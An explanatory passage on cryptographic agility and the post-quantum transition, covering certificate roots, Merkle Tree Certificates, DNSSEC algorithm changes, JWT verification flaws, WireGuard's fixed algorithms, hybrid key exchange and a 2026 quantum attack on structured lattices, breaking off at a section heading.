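The old roots are hard to remove because most website operators use a single certificate for all their visitors. That certificate has to work on new phones as well as on televisions and payment terminals that nobody has updated in years. Operators can't switch to an ML-DSA certificate while some visitors' devices don't support it, so browser makers have to keep the old roots until operators no longer need them.

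One traditional way around this is a cross-signature. When the certification authority Let's Encrypt was new, another authority, IdenTrust, also signed its certificates so that old devices that trusted only IdenTrust would accept them. But a cross-signature can't add support for a new algorithm to a device, so a television that can't check ML-DSA signatures will reject an ML-DSA certificate no matter which authority signed it.

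Google would solve this by giving each server several certificates and letting it pick one for each visitor. The server would need to know which roots the visitor's device trusts, and the ClientHello's list of signature algorithms doesn't include that. In November 2023 Google proposed Trust Expressions, a way for browsers to send this information. Google considered this kind of agility more important than deciding what post-quantum certificates should look like, and recommended against immediately standardising ML-DSA certificates for the public web.

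Several certificates would let modern browsers drop the old roots while old televisions keep working. The televisions would remain exposed until their owners replaced them.

### Post-quantum web certificates

The other obstacle is size. A typical TLS connection includes five signatures. The server signs the handshake, a certificate authority's key signs the website's certificate, and a higher-level key signs the authority's certificate. The other two come from public logs, which record certificates so that people can spot any that an authority shouldn't have issued. The server also sends two public keys, its own and the authority's.

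In ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, each signature is 2,420 bytes and each public key is 1,312. Ahmad puts the total per handshake at 14,724 bytes. According to Google, Cloudflare expected this to slow handshakes by 20% to 40%. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that handshakes would grow past 10 kilobytes and that roughly 5% of connections on real networks would fail. If so, such failures would be more than ten times as common as the server failures Cloudflare found with post-quantum key shares.

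Merkle Tree Certificates avoid sending most of these signatures. The certification authority checks that an applicant controls a domain, as it does now, then adds a record of the domain and its public key to a log. It hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. The authority and another trusted party sign a checkpoint for the whole log, so one set of signatures covers every record in it.

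Browsers download the signed checkpoints in the background and reuse them. When a browser connects to a shop, the server sends a short proof that the shop's record is in the log. The proof consists of the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the browser uses these to recalculate the hash at the top. If the result matches the checkpoint, the record is genuine. For a log with n records and 32-byte hashes, the proof takes up about this much space:

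proof size = 32 × log₂(n) bytes

With about a million records the tree has 20 levels, so the proof is 640 bytes long. The server still has to send its public key and sign the handshake. The table compares this with using ML-DSA-44 throughout, and with using it only for the server's key and handshake signature while the authorities and logs use FN-DSA, a more compact lattice signature:

| | ML-DSA-44 throughout | ML-DSA-44 and FN-DSA | Merkle Tree Certificate |
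|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 12,100 bytes | 5,084 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Public keys | 2,624 bytes | 2,209 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Proof | none | none | 640 bytes |
| Total | 14,724 bytes | 7,293 bytes | 4,372 bytes |

The saving depends on the browser having a recent checkpoint. If it doesn't, the server has to send a standalone certificate that includes the large signatures. Devices that rarely receive updates would therefore get the slowest connections, if they supported the new certificates at all.

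In June 2026 Let's Encrypt chose Merkle Tree Certificates for its transition. Cloudflare has finished a pilot with Chrome and aims to be ready to issue them by the end of March 2027. Chrome won't trust Cloudflare's certificates until Google admits Cloudflare to its programme for post-quantum roots. Cloudflare (2026) has also moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. The deadline covers only Cloudflare's own products and infrastructure, so other companies can still take longer.

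Merkle Tree Certificates make the new signatures small enough to use, but browsers still trust the old roots. Until browser makers remove those roots, an attacker who can forge a traditional certificate doesn't need to attack the new kind.

### Who pays for going first

Suppose 1% of websites still depend on an old algorithm and one browser maker removes it. People who can no longer reach their bank will probably blame the browser, especially if the site still opens in a competitor's. The browser maker loses users straight away. If the bank then upgrades its server, the upgrade works for every browser, so competitors can remove the algorithm later without the complaints.

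A website owner has even less reason to go first. A larger certificate may slow the site down or lock out a few visitors, and it won't stop forgeries while browsers still trust the old roots. Each upgrade brings the removal of those roots a little closer, which benefits everyone, but only the owner bears any slowdown or loss of visitors.

Browser makers removed SSL 3.0 immediately after the POODLE attack because few sites depended on it. But none had removed TLS 1.0 by 2017, when Sullivan estimated that doing so would lock out around 10% of users. Keeping an old option enabled on a server takes almost no effort, and more than 10% of surveyed sites still supported SSL 3.0 three years after POODLE.

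Even a very small failure rate can stop a change. Thomson and Pauly note that a vendor is much less likely to adopt an extension that makes its product less reliable than competing products, even in rare cases. They cite TCP Fast Open, a method for starting internet connections faster. Very few network paths rejected it, but those few were enough to prevent its deployment.

Companies can change these incentives by acting together or by setting a public date. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced at the same time that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020, so users would gain little by switching browsers. A single company can have a similar effect if its product is popular enough. *Intent to Experiment* explains that Chrome's public timeline for Kyber gives engineers at companies with faulty TLS software a reason to prioritize the repair. Engineers who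 couldn't get time to fix a theoretical bug can now name the month in which customers' connections will fail.

### DNSSEC

DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS so that a resolver, the server that looks up addresses for users, can detect forged answers. The key at the top of the DNS hierarchy is used to authenticate the key for ".gov", for example, which is then used to authenticate the key for an agency's domain. Domain owners have been slow to start signing, and those who do sign have had difficulty changing algorithms.

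The US government ordered its agencies to sign their domains by December 2009. Hurst recalls that the agencies had guidance and a pilot to practise on, and that OMB also set a deadline for their compliance plans. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST's public scans still find unsigned federal domains. This delay has more to do with motivation than with the difficulty of replacing an algorithm, since there was no old signature algorithm to replace. A signing mistake can make a domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures, while signing protects the owner only against an attack that most owners have never noticed.

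Changing the algorithm of a signed domain is a separate problem, and it takes several steps:

1. The owner adds signatures made with the new algorithm and keeps the old ones.
2. After old answers have expired from resolvers' memories, the owner publishes the new public key.
3. The operator of the level above replaces its fingerprint of the old key with one of the new key.
4. When the old fingerprint has expired everywhere, the owner removes the old key and signatures.

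A resolver that doesn't support the new algorithm treats the domain as unsigned after the third step. Its users can still reach the site, but they lose protection from forged answers without any warning. The owner could avoid this by leaving both fingerprints in place, but resolvers normally accept either algorithm, so a forger could then use the weaker one. As with web certificates, the new algorithm provides its full protection only after the old one has been removed.

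Even replacing a key without changing the algorithm has been slow at the top of the directory. ICANN, which manages it, introduced the first key in 2010 and replaced it in October 2018 with another that used RSA and the same hash function. It had planned the change for a year earlier but postponed it because some resolvers didn't seem to have the new key.

Ossification made the delay worse. DNSSEC depends on an extension to DNS called EDNS, which some servers couldn't handle. Resolvers worked around this by switching EDNS off for those servers, so the servers' owners had little reason to repair them. In 2019 the makers of resolver software and several large operators removed the workaround on an agreed "flag day". Thomson and Pauly count this as a success, though it took enormous coordination and a small number of domains became unreachable for most users.

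Post-quantum signatures will test DNSSEC again. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* announces that its public resolver can check signatures made with ML-DSA-44. Since 2020, DNS operators have recommended keeping answers sent in a single packet to 1,232 bytes. A 2,420-byte signature is almost twice that limit, so the resolver would usually have to ask again over a slower kind of connection. Domain owners can now try the algorithm with Cloudflare's resolver, but a domain that used only ML-DSA-44 would look unsigned to every resolver that didn't support it.

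## Is it safer to offer no choice of algorithm?

The old algorithms that browser makers struggle to remove are still there because TLS lets each side choose from a list. Some cryptographers argue that a protocol's designer should instead pick one good set of algorithms for everyone to use until a new version of the protocol replaces it. This prevents several kinds of attack but leaves people without an alternative when one of the algorithms fails. The developer of WireGuard, a well-known protocol of this kind, began work on a second version in late 2026.

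### What each extra option costs

Adam Langley set out the case in a 2016 talk and published his notes on his blog, ImperialViolet, as *Cryptographic Agility* (2016). Over the years, standards had defined 25 ciphers and modes for TLS, and people actively used only nine. Langley sorted them by origin:

| Origin | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choices inherited from the 1990s | 11 | RC4, DES, Triple DES |
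| National ciphers from South Korea and Japan | 9 | ARIA, SEED, Camellia |
| Ciphers that suit particular hardware | 5 | AES-GCM, AES-CCM, ChaCha20-Poly1305 |

Langley considers only the last group reasonable. The national ciphers aren't bad, but they do nothing that AES doesn't, and everybody else has to support them. Each cipher also needs its own code. Google's cryptographic library contained 27,000 lines of scripts just to generate fast code for AES-GCM. More code means more bugs, and researchers and testers have less time for each algorithm when there are more of them. Housley, who favours negotiation, also warns that rarely used algorithms can contain undetected bugs.

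A weak option can harm even people who would never choose it. In the 1990s the US government restricted the strength of encryption in exported products, so the designers of early web encryption included a weak form of RSA with 512-bit keys. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make modern browsers use this weak form, in an attack called FREAK. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University described the attack at a 2016 workshop, reported in the National Academies' *Engineering at Scale and User Implications*. About 30% of servers with certificates that browsers trusted still supported the weak keys, and three TLS libraries had the same bug.

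A related attack, Logjam, worked even if the browser didn't support the weak options. The server's key exchange message didn't indicate whether its values were for the normal or the export version. In versions of TLS before 1.3, the server's signature didn't cover the choice of cipher suite, and the final check on the handshake depended on the keys the two sides had just agreed on. An attacker who broke the weak key exchange fast enough could forge that check.

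Green also described a 2014 computer-assisted proof that the TLS handshake is secure if the browser and the server support only secure algorithms. TLS's designers had assumed it was enough for the two sides to have one secure algorithm in common. The result is a strong argument against keeping old options "just in case", although TLS 1.3 has since removed many of them and made the server sign the whole handshake.

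People who aren't cryptographers also have to choose among the options. Langley observed that companies were launching products with algorithms that browser makers hoped to remove within a few years. The products worked at launch, so their makers had no warning. In one case, Google disabled an old option and cut off some televisions, about 0.001% of users. After complaints, Google restored the option and gave the manufacturer a deadline to update the televisions.

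### JSON Web Tokens

When someone logs in to a website, the server often gives the browser a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed message such as "logged in as admin". The browser sends it with later requests so the user doesn't have to log in again. A token consists of a header, the message and a signature. The header names the signature algorithm to allow for cryptographic agility, as Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026) explain in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, a draft IETF guide.

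In early 2015 Tim McLean found two serious flaws in several widely used JWT libraries, and Spilman (2015) alerted a security mailing list in *Signature Bypass in several JSON Web Token Libraries (CVEs Needed?)*. McLean (2015) explains in *Critical vulnerabilities in JSON Web Token libraries* that both flaws have the same cause. The server uses the token's header to decide how to check the signature, before it has verified that the header is genuine. An attacker who forges a token can therefore choose how the server checks it.

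The first flaw involves an algorithm called "none", which means the token has no signature. The standard includes it for tokens already protected in some other way, and it is one of only two algorithms that every implementation must support. Some libraries treated a token marked "none" as correctly signed, even when the server had supplied a key to check it. Anyone could therefore write a token that gave them administrator access.

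The other flaw, key confusion, arises because JWT supports two kinds of signature. With RSA, the server signs with its private key and checks with the public one. With HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key, the server uses the same key for both. Many libraries checked both kinds with a single function that took only the token and a key. A server set up for RSA passed in its public key, but if the token's header specified HMAC, the library used that public key as the HMAC secret. The public key isn't secret, so anyone could forge a token that passed the check.

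McLean recommended adding the algorithm to the command, so that the server chooses it:

```
verify(token, key)               # the token chooses the algorithm
verify(token, algorithm, key)    # the server chooses the algorithm
```

A server that needs several algorithms should have a separate key for each. The token can contain a key number, which the server uses to look up both the key and its algorithm. An attacker can still put any key number in the token, but he can't make the server use a key with the wrong algorithm.

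The server can still change algorithms under this rule by adding a key for the new algorithm and later deleting the old key, as in the Tink example.

Programmers have kept making the same mistakes. *JOSE* (Madden, 2026), a draft that would deprecate "none", cites a website with 17 public reports of software wrongly accepting it. Madden lists ten flaws from 2017 to 2023, three of which have severity scores above 9 out of 10. Some programmers tried to block the word "none", but their software ignored capitalization when it read the algorithm's name, so an attacker could get past the block with "noNE". Sheffer and colleagues therefore recommend listing the algorithms that a server accepts instead of the ones it rejects.

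Key confusion came back in January 2026 in Hono, a framework for building web applications. MITRE's *JWT Algorithm Confusion via Unsafe Default (HS256) in Hono JWT Middleware* (2026) rates its severity 8.2. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-22817*, the token's header could influence the check if the server's key didn't specify an algorithm. Hono's developers fixed this by requiring programmers to name the algorithm, nearly eleven years after McLean recommended it.

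*Three New Attacks Against JSON Web Tokens* (Tervoort, 2023) criticises JWT for letting the attacker name the algorithm and for leaving developers to choose among algorithms when experts could have picked one strong set. McLean wanted to drop the algorithm's name from the header. Sheffer and colleagues keep it but require the server to check that it matches the key, and they still tell developers to design their applications for crypto-agility. The flaws show that an unchecked message shouldn't choose the algorithm, but not that a server should support only one.

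### Why each algorithm needs its own key

Acar, Belenkiy and colleagues (2010) proved in *Cryptographic Agility and Its Relation to Circular Encryption* that using one key with two algorithms is not always safe, even if both algorithms are secure. They use "agility" more narrowly than usual, calling a primitive agile if "multiple, individually secure schemes can securely share the same key". They wanted to know whether a company could add a new algorithm without distributing new keys, which is expensive and easy to get wrong. They exclude the case in which somebody has broken the old algorithm, because the attack may also have exposed the key.

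Their simplest counterexample involves a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key K and an input x and returns an output that looks random to anyone without the key. Take any secure function F₁ and define a second one by flipping every bit of the output:

F₁(K, x) = y

F₂(K, x) = y with every 0 changed to 1 and every 1 changed to 0

Flipping every bit of a random-looking string gives another random-looking string, so F₂ is as secure as F₁. But if both use the same key, an attacker can ask for both outputs on the same input and see that they differ in every bit. Two random 128-bit strings would do so with a probability of only 1 in 2^128.

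The same trick defeats encryption that also detects tampering. If the second cipher encrypts exactly like the first and then flips every bit, an attacker can take a message encrypted with the first, flip every bit and submit the result for decryption with the second. The system accepts the message as valid and decrypts it.

Acar and colleagues asked the question for several primitives:

| Primitive | Can any two secure schemes share a key? |
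|---|---|
| Collision-resistant hash functions | Yes |
| Public-key encryption, if attackers can't get messages decrypted | Yes |
| Public-key encryption, if attackers can get other messages decrypted | No |
| Secret-key encryption, with or without tamper detection | No |
| Message authentication codes, such as HMAC | No |
| Digital signatures | No |
| Pseudorandom functions | No |

The hardest case was the weak pseudorandom function, which only has to look random on inputs that the attacker can't choose. Bit-flipping doesn't work there, because the attacker can't ask for both outputs on the same input. Acar and colleagues first guessed that any two such functions could share a key, but couldn't prove it. They eventually found a counterexample in two mathematical groups with generators g₁ and g₂. With a shared key x and random inputs y and z, the two functions return:

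(g₁^y, g₁^(y/x)) and (g₂^z, g₂^(xz))

Under fairly standard assumptions, each pair looks random by itself. But the two groups have a pairing, an operation e that takes one element from each group and multiplies their exponents. The key cancels out:

e(g₁^(y/x), g₂^(xz)) = e(g₁, g₂)^(yz) = e(g₁^y, g₂^z)

An attacker who sees both pairs can test whether this equation holds. For random values it almost never would.

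The theorem means that separate security proofs for two algorithms aren't enough to justify sharing a key between them. The examples are artificial, and not every pair of real ciphers fails, but shared keys have led to practical attacks. The DROWN attack of 2016 used a server's support for SSL 2.0, a protocol from 1995, to decrypt modern TLS connections that relied on the same RSA key.

The remedy is to give each algorithm its own key, but a company doesn't have to distribute more keys to do this. Acar and colleagues show that it can keep one master key and use a pseudorandom function to derive a separate key from it for each encryption scheme. Any number of secure schemes can then share the master key safely, so the company can replace any of them, as long as it keeps the same pseudorandom function.

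### One set at a time

Jason Donenfeld designed WireGuard for virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a device's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another machine. Every WireGuard connection uses Curve25519 for key exchange, ChaCha20-Poly1305 for encryption and BLAKE2s for hashing. The two machines don't exchange lists of supported algorithms, so an attacker can't delete the strong ones to force a weaker choice. The original Linux version took fewer than 4,000 lines of code, partly because it didn't have to negotiate algorithms. But if one of the algorithms is broken, every endpoint has to update.

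Scott Arciszewski introduced PASETO in 2018 as an alternative to JSON Web Tokens. A PASETO token begins with a version number and a purpose. A "v4.public" token is always signed with the elliptic-curve algorithm Ed25519, and a "v4.local" token is encrypted, also by a single fixed method. Version 3 uses different algorithms for organisations that need NIST-approved ones. A developer picks a version and a purpose but never combines algorithms. An attacker could still write the wrong version on a token, so PASETO also ties each key to one version and one purpose.

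Langley separates the number of algorithms from the ability to add new ones. For adding them, he advises designers to "have one joint and keep it well oiled". TLS extensions sometimes contain further extension points, but these have often ossified before anyone needed them. For the algorithms themselves, he recommends one option, or maybe two. The second could serve devices without AES hardware, which run ChaCha20-Poly1305 much faster than AES.

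### What happens when the only option fails

Housley agrees that a single set of algorithms makes a protocol simpler, because nobody has to negotiate or configure anything. But even such a protocol needs a version number, and when an algorithm fails, people have to write a new specification, build it into products and install those products. The first Wi-Fi standard had only one encryption method, WEP, and its designers shaped many details of the protocol around it. When researchers found WEP was weak, replacing it took a very large effort, partly because of those details.

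Housley also describes how slowly SHA-256 replaced SHA-1. Engineers wrote the specifications and the code fairly promptly, but widespread use took more than five years. Many software companies saved the new algorithm for their next major release. Owners of home equipment often couldn't find the new firmware, or the manufacturer hadn't made any. Service providers waited until all their customers were ready. A protocol with one fixed set of algorithms would face the same delays, and in the meantime everyone would be using the broken algorithm.

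Operators can respond to an attack faster when a protocol offers several options. In 2011 researchers published BEAST, an attack on the way TLS used block ciphers, and many website operators switched to RC4 by changing a setting. RC4 later turned out to be insecure too. When the CRIME attack exploited TLS's compression feature, operators stopped it by turning compression off. A second option helps only if it's sound, and Housley wants any fallback to differ enough from the main algorithm that one discovery doesn't break both. He also wants people to use the fallback routinely, so that they find its bugs before they need it.

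A new version also has to coexist with the old one. While a company updates its laptops, its VPN server has to support both versions or cut off the laptops that still have version 1. If the updated laptops fall back to version 1 whenever version 2 fails, an attacker can make version 2 fail to force them back, as with the browsers that fell back to SSL 3.0. Green warned at the workshop that if designers don't build agility into a protocol, "other people do it for us", and do it dangerously.

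The company could switch every laptop on the same day, but devices that need safety certification can take years to update. The whole internet can't switch in a day either, which is why *Crypto Agility* (Bellovin, 2016) calls agility mandatory. Bellovin also warns that agility adds new ways to fail and that most organisations will get negotiation wrong.

### WireGuard's next version

WireGuard has no alternative to Curve25519, which a large quantum computer would break. Tailscale, whose VPN service uses WireGuard, noted that the NSA's announcement of 2 December 2026 about the AI companies' discoveries didn't identify the affected cryptography. On the day of the announcement, Donenfeld (2026) used *Post Quantum WireGuard, WireGuard v2, ongoing AI discoveries, and so forth* to tell users what they could do immediately and what he was planning.

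WireGuard already has an optional 256-bit pre-shared key, a secret that two machines know in advance and mix into their handshake. If they exchanged it securely offline, an attacker who breaks Curve25519 still can't read their traffic. Donenfeld is confident that nobody will break the remaining 256-bit encryption. But the keys are hard to distribute. If 100 devices all connect directly to one another and each pair needs its own key, somebody has to distribute 4,950 keys.

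Two machines can also open an ordinary WireGuard tunnel, run a post-quantum key exchange inside it, and use the result as the pre-shared key. Donenfeld believes some VPN providers already do this. An eavesdropper who records everything and breaks Curve25519 later will see the post-quantum exchange but won't be able to work out its secret. But an attacker who can already break Curve25519 when the exchange takes place could impersonate one of the machines, unless the exchange has its own post-quantum authentication.

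Donenfeld has also begun investigating a WireGuard v2. He describes the original design as "versioned crypto", in which a new version replaces broken algorithms like any other software fix. But he admits it will be hard to keep WireGuard's best properties with the available post-quantum algorithms. For example, an administrator can paste a Curve25519 public key into a settings file as 44 characters, while an ML-KEM-768 key would take 1,580 characters.

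A WireGuard server also doesn't answer strangers, so someone scanning the network can't easily find it. This works because a device can combine its own long-term key with the server's into a shared secret that proves its identity in its first message. This isn't possible with ML-KEM, because the server would first have to send the device something to decrypt. A signature could prove the device's identity immediately, but even the smallest ML-DSA signature is too large for one packet.

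Rather than wait for version 2, Tailscale released version 1.106 of its own software that week, the first step in a transition it had begun earlier in the year. When two devices both have the new version, they add an ML-KEM-768 exchange to the WireGuard handshake, making it a hybrid. Otherwise they use the standard handshake. Tailscale has therefore added a choice to a protocol designed to have none, much as Green predicted. The fallback is safe only if an attacker can't make a new device look like an old one. The cryptographer Deirdre Connolly worked with Tailscale to review the change, but the company's announcement doesn't explain how the devices learn each other's version.

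### Few options and a tested way to change them

The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Langley would allow one or two options, and Housley would ideally have two independent sets, one of them as a fallback. Both want engineers to retire old algorithms and to keep testing the mechanism for adding new ones. PASETO's developers change all the algorithms together, so nobody has to check whether a new signature works with an old cipher. They have done this once, in 2021, when they replaced versions 1 and 2 with versions 3 and 4.

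WireGuard's users have never had to change versions, so by Langley's own standard its only mechanism for replacing algorithms is untested. Donenfeld could avoid a dangerous fallback by applying the rule from JSON Web Tokens. WireGuard administrators already enter each machine's public key by hand. If version 2 uses a new kind of key, a laptop that has the server's version 2 key could refuse to connect with version 1. The server could still accept version 1 from laptops that haven't updated, and an attacker couldn't force the updated laptops back to version 1.

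A single set of algorithms works for a company that sets up both ends of its connections. A browser has no record of what most websites support, so it has to find out when it connects. A short list of strong algorithms with authenticated negotiation is probably safer for the web. A single set is easier to get right for a VPN whose owner can update every device within days.

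## What if the replacement algorithm may be weak as well?

Tailscale and the browser makers run ML-KEM together with an older key exchange because the new algorithm could fail too. This has already happened to SIKE, a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards that Google and Cloudflare tried in real browser traffic in 2019. SIKE's main attraction was its small messages. The version in the trial sent 330 bytes one way and 346 the other, less than a third of what ML-KEM-768 sends in each direction.

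On 5 July 2022 NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round of evaluation. By the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken it. Their program recovered a private key for the version in the trial in about an hour on a single processor core, and improvements soon cut that to about ten minutes. The largest version of SIKE took less than a day to break.

A private key in the trial version amounts to a path of 137 steps between elliptic curves, with about three choices at each step. Guessing the whole path would take up to 3^137 attempts. But each side published where its path takes two known points, because the other side needed this to finish the calculation. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to turn those points into a test for part of a path, so an attacker could work out the steps a few at a time.

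Anyone who recorded the 2019 traffic can now recover the SIKE secrets with a PC. To decrypt the traffic, they would also have to break X25519, because Google and Cloudflare had combined the two in a hybrid. If the trial had used SIKE alone, the recordings would be readable today. A large quantum computer could break X25519, so the recordings have lost the extra protection the trial was meant to give them and are about as safe as any other traffic from 2019.

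### How a hybrid combines two secrets

With the hybrid X25519MLKEM768, the browser and the server each end up with two 32-byte secrets. They join these end to end and feed them into a key-derivation function (KDF), which mixes its inputs and returns keys that look random:

K = KDF(s₁ ‖ s₂, H)

Here s₁ is the secret from ML-KEM, s₂ is the one from X25519, H is the hash of the ClientHello and ServerHello, and K stands for the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake.

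The mixing is essential. If the two sides instead built a 256-bit key from 128 bits of each secret, an attacker who broke ML-KEM would know half the key and have only 128 bits left to guess. With a KDF, an attacker who knows s₁ learns nothing useful about K.

K stays secret if at least one of s₁ and s₂ remains unknown to the attacker, and if the KDF's output looks random whenever either part of its input is secret. The output must look random even if the attacker chose the other part, since someone who has broken one algorithm may be able to manipulate its half of the exchange.

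The hash H ties the keys to the messages that produced them. X25519 ignores one of the 256 bits in a public value, so an attacker can flip that bit in transit and both sides will still compute the same s₂ from different messages. Federico Giacon, Felix Heuer and Bertram Poettering showed in 2018 that hashing two secrets together isn't always enough against an attacker who alters messages, and that including the messages in the hash fixes this. In TLS, the flipped bit changes H, so the two sides get different keys and the connection fails.

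A hybrid sends little more data than ML-KEM by itself and adds very little computing time. ML-KEM-768 sends a total of 2,272 bytes in both directions, and X25519 adds 64, or less than 3%. On a modern laptop, each algorithm takes well under a tenth of a millisecond, and ML-KEM is usually faster. The 4% slowdown that Google measured came mainly from the larger messages, which a browser would also have to send with ML-KEM alone.

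### Hybrid signatures

To combine two signature algorithms, the signer signs the same message with both. Signatures don't produce a shared secret, so there is nothing to mix. As with program files that carry two signatures, a forger has to break both algorithms only if the recipient's software requires both signatures to be valid.

Protocol designers can enforce this by treating the pair as one algorithm with its own identifier and one combined key, so that a program cannot check only one of the two signatures. The latest version of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, offers such keys, combining ML-DSA-44 with the elliptic-curve signature Ed25519. Valsorda recommends switching to them. Together, the two signatures take up 2,484 bytes, including 64 for Ed25519.

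The case for hybrids is weaker for signatures than for key exchange. If somebody breaks ML-DSA, browser makers can stop accepting it, but nobody can add a second algorithm to the key exchange in traffic that an attacker has already recorded. Hybrid signatures make the most sense where the recipient can't later change which signatures it accepts, as with a trust anchor in a chip's permanent memory.

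### Anthropic's attack on structured lattices

ML-KEM replaced SIKE as the new half of the hybrid, and in late 2026 it came under suspicion itself. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results it had found using unreleased Claude models. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks earlier. *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (每日天使, 2026), a Chinese-language account, says that the papers run to 541 pages and that AI models also wrote computer-checkable proofs of all 132 main theorems. The first and longest paper describes a quantum attack on the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on.

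An ML-KEM public key hides a secret in a set of linear equations with small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equations with school algebra. In ML-KEM-768, the coefficients fill a table of 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 numbers. If all of them were random, the lattice would be unstructured. ML-KEM's designers instead divided the table into nine square blocks of 256 rows each. Within a block, each row is the one above it shifted by one place, and the number that falls off the end moves to the front with its sign reversed. The first row therefore determines the whole block, so 2,304 numbers describe the entire table. This makes the keys smaller and the calculations faster.

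Lattices with this structure are called module lattices. Their degree n is the size of a block, and their rank k is the number of blocks along each side. ML-KEM-768 has n = 256 and k = 3.

Cryptographers can restate the equations as a lattice in which the secret and the errors together form an unusually short vector. In a module lattice, shifting that vector in the same way as the rows gives more vectors of the same length, so an attacker can look for a whole family of short vectors instead of just one. Together they span a part of the lattice where the points lie unusually close together. According to 每日天使, the attack searches for this dense part. A quantum computer takes random samples from a related lattice, and an ordinary computer uses them to reconstruct a series of layers in order of density. The secret is in the densest layer, and the attacker can quickly check the answer.

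Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains why this surprised cryptographers. The new attack exploits the structure of module lattices, which the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored.

### Why deployed keys are still safe

For a fixed k, the attack takes about n^O(log n) steps, which mathematicians call quasi-polynomial time. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. With all the constants set to one, the difference looks like this:

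| n | Polynomial, n³ | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log₂ n) | Exponential, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |

Attacking ML-KEM would take far more than the 2^64 steps in the first row, which a large organisation could manage. The constants are enormous, and the exponent also grows with the rank, k. The full running time is roughly n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is some fixed power of k, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry that assessed Anthropic's drafts.

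CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far out of reach. 每日天使 reports that some steps against ML-KEM-512 would involve lattices with so many dimensions that nobody could write down a single vector. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimates that the attack would need quantum computers that don't exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy.

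ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels in a way that makes the new attack require more computation. They raise k and keep n at 256, whereas the attack's advantage over older methods grows with n. FN-DSA, the compact lattice signature, reaches its higher level by raising n from 512 to 1,024, but Ryan considers these sizes much too small for the attack as well.

The harder question is whether somebody will improve the attack. Just before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody could still consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers, and that constants "very often are improved". After the release, he added in an update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the computation required is also exponential in a power of the rank. He now thinks the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on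 whether anyone can improve that part. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

Valsorda draws a more optimistic conclusion. The papers show that AI labs are examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and that the best attack they have found is purely theoretical. This is evidence in the algorithms' favor, though it covers only what labs have published so far. Anthropic still ranks the two among the strongest public-key algorithms, but says it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

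CIRG also mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. Researchers have used the refutation to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers. These attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, but they still matter for judging the long-term risk because the lattices' structure has now helped two different kinds of attack.

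### What the other three papers add

The remaining papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. They consist mostly of reductions, which are proofs that anyone who could solve one problem could use the same method to solve another. If the second problem is hard, the first must be hard too.

One paper proves that an attacker who could solve random equations with errors could use a quantum computer to find nearly shortest vectors in any lattice. Mathematicians have studied the shortest-vector problem for much longer than they have studied lattice-based encryption, so it is a more reassuring foundation. Another shows that solving such equations when the errors are small is equivalent, for a quantum computer, to finding a full set of short vectors. The last paper constructs a public-key encryption scheme and proves, without any quantum steps, that it is secure if it's hard to tell a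 lattice with a very short vector from one whose shortest vector is about n times longer.

Reductions like these describe what happens as the lattices grow, and they don't prove that a particular key length is safe. CIRG still regards the findings, together with Anthropic's report that it found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, as meaningful evidence for the security of those lattices. A failed search is more convincing when outsiders know how hard somebody tried, so CIRG wants AI labs to publish which systems resisted attack, what the labs tried and how much effort they spent.

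When NIST chose structured lattices in 2022, Aaronson asked people why it didn't simply accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and says he never got a fully satisfying answer. The size increase is part of the answer. FrodoKEM, the best-known key exchange based on unstructured lattices, needs about 31,000 bytes for both directions, nearly 14 times as many as ML-KEM-768, which is roughly as strong. The browser's half alone would fill more than ten network packets, and some servers already failed when the ClientHello needed two.

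### The review group's advice

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. An organisation that stopped would keep relying on algorithms such as RSA and X25519, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Ryan likewise tells operators who already use ML-KEM to leave it alone for now, because they are more likely to expose data by making a mistake while hurriedly changing keys than by keeping it.

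The group also advises organisations to choose the highest security level that each application can support. This adds fairly little overhead to a key exchange. ML-KEM-1024 sends 864 bytes more than ML-KEM-768, and its higher rank means that both the old attacks and the new one need more computation.

CIRG encourages hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations, and agile systems that let people replace a single scheme quickly. It recommends most strongly that NIST and other bodies standardise more public-key algorithms with diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency". This advice is the hardest to follow, because standards bodies take years to evaluate a new algorithm and the algorithm may fail the evaluation.

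### The available spares

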